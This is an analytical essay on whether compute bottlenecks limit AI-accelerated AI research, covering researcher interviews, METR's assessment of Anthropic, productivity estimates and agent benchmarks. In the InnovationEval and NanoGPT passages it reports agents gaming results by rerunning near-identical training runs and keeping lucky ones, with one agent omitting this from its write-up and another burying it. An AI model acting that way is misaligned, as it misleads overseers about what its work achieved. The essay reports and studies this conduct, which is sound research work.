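Labour can replace compute when it helps researchers learn the same amount from fewer or smaller runs. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas in runs of 1,000 GPU-hours each. If a bug spoils one run in five, the laboratory needs 125 runs on average to get 100 usable results, or 125,000 GPU-hours. With more labour, it could reduce that in four ways:

1. Careful checking removes the bugs before the runs start, which brings the total down to 100,000 GPU-hours.
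2. The laboratory first tests every idea at a tenth of the size and repeats only the best 20 at full size, for a total of 30,000.
3. Researchers watch the full-size runs and stop ten of them a fifth of the way through because they are clearly failing, which leaves 22,000.
4. Before any testing, researchers study earlier results and discard 50 ideas that were never going to work, which leaves 17,000.

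The laboratory now tests its ideas with about a seventh of the compute. But the last three savings can also make it miss good ideas, such as methods that start slowly or only work in large models. Some of the gains are limited too. For example, fixing bugs saves no more compute once there are none left.

The fourth saving depends on judgement, which researchers often call taste. *TasteVal* (2026) tests this skill in AI systems by giving them 40 GPU-hours for experiments while a separate agent writes and runs the code. Early results from other tests are mixed. *PrimeScientist* (2026) reports better results from fewer attempts on one set of tasks, but in *MLS-Bench* (2026), agents that used more compute did not reliably improve more.

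### What five researchers guessed

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replace each employee at their company. Each copy has the employee's skills but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, and the company has extra compute to run the copies. The main question was how long it would then take to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years.

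The report summarises the answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times. The table shows each researcher's answers converted into speed-ups. The last three columns give separate guesses about how much faster the experimental part of a project would be.

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller runs where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
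| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | less than for bugs | more than for bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. They disagreed about how much choosing experiments better would help. One thought that many people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another thought it could help a lot, because a few experiments are worth far more than the rest.

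They also disagreed about how useful small runs are. Researcher 3 expected a tenfold gain from them, but one interviewee warned that training on human feedback may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. One interviewee thought fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, was a better use of abundant labour because it takes little compute and depends more on skilled people.

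The guesses barely narrow down ρ. With a = 0.5 and 900 times the labour, a twofold speed-up corresponds to a ρ of about −1 and a 20-fold speed-up to about −0.07, which covers most of the range in dispute. The interviewers found the five through their own professional contacts and thought their views best represented people who expect fast progress. The scenario also leaves out researchers more able than today's, whose contribution is one of Davidson's main reasons for expecting a higher ceiling.

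### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think more analysis of the existing data will add little, and propose experiments instead. The most direct is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and count the improvements they find. If those with a tenth of the compute find nearly as many, people can make up for a shortage of compute by working differently. Random assignment matters because companies normally give their best researchers the most chips, so an ordinary comparison would mix the effects of talent and compute.

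A second experiment would test how well methods developed in small training runs work in much larger ones. If most still help, automated researchers could do much of their work in small runs. A third would measure how much past progress came from better data and how much from better algorithms, by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if most of that progress came from data. They admit that experiments will not settle everything, partly because only a few companies can afford to test a method at the largest scale.

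Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI labour instead. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers would be more useful for estimating a than ρ, because doubling labour gives almost the same speed-up for every value of ρ that Davidson considers likely. An experiment could vary the amount of AI labour a hundredfold. With a = 0.5, the speed-up from a hundredfold increase would be 10 if ρ is 0, 6 if it is −0.2 and 4 if it is −0.4, and these differences are large enough to measure. *RSIGym* (2026) provides a test environment in which experimenters can change an AI researcher's budget for data, training and evaluation while keeping the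 task the same. To estimate ρ, they would also have to vary how many agents work on the task, or how long each agent can think.

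## What automated researchers have achieved with limited compute

AI systems already do much of the coding at leading laboratories. In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, and found that the company's progress had sped up a great deal. METR and Epoch AI also gave agents a research problem and a supply of GPU time and left them to work alone, but the agents achieved little. These findings are consistent because AI at Anthropic mostly helps people do research and seldom replaces them.

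### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

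Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

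Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it is. The data include models that Anthropic never released, dated by when most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the latest of these raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

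METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Growth in training compute raises scores every year, but it can make them rise faster only if that growth speeds up. METR thought causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

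Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, the parts that would help most in judging whether compute limits the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but METR's published report does not include the analysis behind that judgement. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

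METR has at times disagreed with Anthropic's conclusions. In May 2026 it found that a staff survey in one of the company's risk reports gave little evidence of how risky automated research was. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

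### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed that threshold. The company set it at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, then estimates how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become:

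1. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute. Suppose each contributed half of the old growth. If total growth doubles and the contribution of compute stays the same, the contribution of algorithms must triple. If algorithms had contributed two thirds, it must grow 2.5-fold. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If they matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, the pace grows as the square root of labour. Labour must therefore have become 4 to 9 times as productive.
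3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour must keep growing faster to hold the new pace. Cotra's best guess for today is about 10.

By her definition, a tenfold gain gives every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. She notes that Anthropic staff report a similar gain, about twelvefold. That figure comes from informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

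Karthik Tadepalli is more cautious. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that does not rule out faster growth in research compute. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which

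software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If both inputs become 2.5 times as large as they would otherwise have been, progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If only labour increases by that factor, progress becomes 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 55% of the joint effect to labour reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%.

The table shows how large a gain in labour each set of assumptions requires. The number ρ sets how easily labour can replace experiments.

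| Assumptions | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, ρ = 0, compute on its old path (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| The same, with ρ = −0.2 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Labour has a weight of one third, ρ = 0 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Research compute grows as much as labour (Tadepalli) | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, and has no figures for what Anthropic did. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, notes that he assumes each extra unit of compute costs the same. If the cost rises steeply because the company has to take chips away from its customers, AI accounts for more of the increase. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made them more useful, we could also say AI caused the whole increase. But Tadepalli's division between AI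 and compute is the relevant one for forecasting what happens when chips are scarce.

Employees' accounts support the view that compute matters more now. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now try far more of them. Another, quoted by Barlark, was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". We would expect this if labour and experiments are complements, but it does not show how close the limit is. Even if algorithms are improving three times as fast, that is below a ceiling of 6, the low one that Davidson finds implausible. Cotra's formula has no ceiling, so we cannot use her estimate to tell whether there is one.

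### Rediscovering a training method

At Anthropic, people and AI systems work together with a large and partly secret budget. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests what agents can do by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving 3,000 GPU-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 and asking them to invent a better method for training a model after pretraining. The agents had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

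The standard of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it made training much slower. At equal running time, and without the parts that broke the rules of the task, it achieved 15%. Even this smaller improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

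Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If the scores of identical runs vary at random, the best of ten will typically beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, even when the method has no effect. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

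More GPU time would probably not have helped much, since the agents spent some of what they had on these repeats. Besides ideas, the agents lacked the skill to carry one out and the judgement to tell a bad idea from a bad first attempt. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, yet both fell short of its result. Fable 5.1 began to program SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In another test, Fable 5 received the full text of the paper and also failed to match its result.

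The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because SDPO is a published success, and many human projects with 3,000 GPU-hours also end without one. InnovationEval has also used only one method so far, so the result may depend on that choice. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

### The budget at which people become better value

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which counts labour and compute together. It is the budget at which an agent improves a result as much as people would with the same money. The agent is better value until the budget exceeds that amount, after which people are.

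METR tested automated researchers on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Six runs with different models started from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. The agents' budget covered their own running costs and their experiments. METR estimated that each 1% of speedup costs very roughly $2,500 in labour when people do the work.

After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' estimated horizons (the spending level at which people become better value) ranged from zero to $3,000. People would improve the record by about 1.2% with $3,000, so an agent with that horizon had cut about one second from the record by that point. An agent that kept pace with people up to $10,000 would have improved it by 4%.

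GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs, because the models had only been selecting lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and METR thought that about 70% of them would meet the contest organiser's standards.

Compute was the largest expense but probably didn't limit the gains. The agents had constant access to four H100 machines, each able to finish about 40 training runs an hour, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs. METR thinks a more economical set-up would have achieved the same gains for less money, but not much larger gains.

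METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only certain apples. The agents quickly find the solutions within their reach, and running the same agent again finds few new ones. This would explain why they beat people on small budgets and lose on large ones. It also suggests that the agents needed a wider range of ideas more than they needed chips. The test did not include teams of people and agents, which may do much better than either alone.

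### Automated search on small models

Karpathy's autoresearch is another example of automated search. An agent changes a small training program, runs it, keeps the change if a chosen score improves, and repeats. Owen and Bye say AI can already do this kind of open-ended optimisation. This method suits small models because each test takes little compute and the agent can work overnight without supervision.

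Such a search needs a way to rule out lucky results. If an agent tries 200 changes that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, it will keep about ten of them. Testing those ten again with fresh runs typically leaves at most one. This second round takes very little compute on a model that trains in minutes, so the failures of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were due to their method, and a little more compute, used well, could have prevented them.

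The changes may still fail on a larger model. METR points out that it may be unclear how much a new pretraining method helps a leading model until someone has spent millions of dollars on training. Laboratories can do cheaper trial runs, and improvements to later stages of training or to running a finished model are often easier to check.

The history of the speedrun is encouraging, since most of the early gain survived on a model twelve times as large, and Muon was later used to train a model with a trillion weights. But people found those improvements, and an agent's may not carry over as well, because a search that simply tunes settings may produce changes that fit only one size of model.

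Automated search also shifts the demand for compute to the larger tests. If an agent finds 20 promising changes and each needs its own trial with a hundredth of the final run's compute, the trials together use a fifth as much compute as the final run. A laboratory could test all 20 changes in a single trial with a twentieth of the compute, but if the combination failed, it would not know which change caused the failure. Good judgement about how to group the changes would save a lot of compute.

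### What the companies report

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If programming took 60% of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the same work would take 0.4 + 0.6/8 = 0.475 of the time, so the researcher would be about 2.1 times as productive. Kwa (2026), of METR, also infers a more than twofold gain from the eightfold figure. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

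Surveys are hard to interpret because people can mean different things by "productive". The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's May 2026 survey were in the value of people's work, while the median answer for speed was 3 times. An employee who finishes more low-priority tasks can be much faster without adding much to the next model. Participants put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and METR reports that they expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

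Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning, under which a fourfold gain would make AI worth as much to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level with the Mythos model. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's estimate is well above his forecast.

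The extra labour from coding models uses chips that could otherwise run experiments, so OpenAI has to divide its research compute between the two. By the company's figures, the share that runs coding models grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

Suppose agents do all the research labour, compute is split between agents and experiments, and labour is proportional to the agents' compute. Suppose also that the pace of research is labour^(1/3) × experiments^(2/3). Raising the agents' share of compute from 1% to 10% then gives ten times the labour for 9% fewer experiments, and research goes about twice as fast. Going from 10% to a third speeds it up by another 22%. Beyond a third, the loss of experiments outweighs the extra labour, and at 60% research is 13% slower than at the best point. Giving agents more compute can therefore speed up research a lot at first, even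 if compute later becomes a hard limit.

Anthropic has also published its pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text. The figures appeared in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), after OpenAI had published its own. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Loss falls over time at both companies. Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems of benchmarks, but it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

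The release also included a statement about compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, and a reply to it, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often much less. That limit, which includes reinforcement learning, is a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model. According to the reply, Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

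This weakens the argument that better algorithms are of little use without larger training runs. It also affects how many large experiments a company can run. If its final runs stay at 10²⁶ FLOP while its total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the number of full-size tests it can run also grows 3.3-fold a year. But Anthropic may have learned how to train these models partly from its larger ones, for example by distillation, so their training compute may understate what it took to develop them.

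### Whether the loop sustains itself

A company can progress twice as fast without having started an intelligence explosion. The model that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026 breaks the strength of the self-improvement loop into two parts. Without more people or chips, progress accelerates only if

s + r × c > 1.

Here s is the percentage by which research output, meaning new algorithmic improvements, rises when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient and AI's help stays constant. It is usually below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capability by c%, and a 1% increase in capability raises research output by r%. If s is 0.4, c is 0.5 and r is 1, then s + cr is 0.9. Algorithms that are 1% better then produce only 0.9% more improvement, so progress gradually slows in percentage terms. If r rises to 1.4, s + cr is 1.1 and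 progress accelerates.

Their threshold was a 15% increase in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the estimated increase was 9%. At 15%, productivity would have risen 9.4-fold instead of fourfold over the 16 points used for that estimate. That is close to Cotra's later guess of 10 and below the 12 in Anthropic's staff polls.

That comparison is too generous, because Anthropic's models also improved between the two estimates. If they gained another eight points, for example, a tenfold increase over all 24 would be 10% per point, and a twelvefold increase would be 11%. For the future, though, the effect of the latest points matters most. Going from fourfold to twelvefold over the last eight points would be 15% per point, right at the threshold, while going from fourfold to tenfold would be 12%. If the true gain is only twofold, as METR's survey suggests, the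 average over 24 points is 3% per point.

The later evidence therefore makes a self-sustaining acceleration more plausible than it looked in September, but it does not show that one has begun. Cotra derives her tenfold figure from the acceleration itself, so the figure is not independent evidence of the cause. The threshold applies to progress made without growth in research compute, but Anthropic's research compute was growing while METR measured its progress. If Tadepalli is right, research labour may be only two to three times as productive, which would leave the loop far below the threshold.

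Figures for research compute would help settle this disagreement. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI does, and it gives Anthropic's first figures. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators check the numbers. Several years of these figures would show whether compute for experiments grew faster as research sped up, or whether AI sped up the research using the compute Anthropic would have had anyway.
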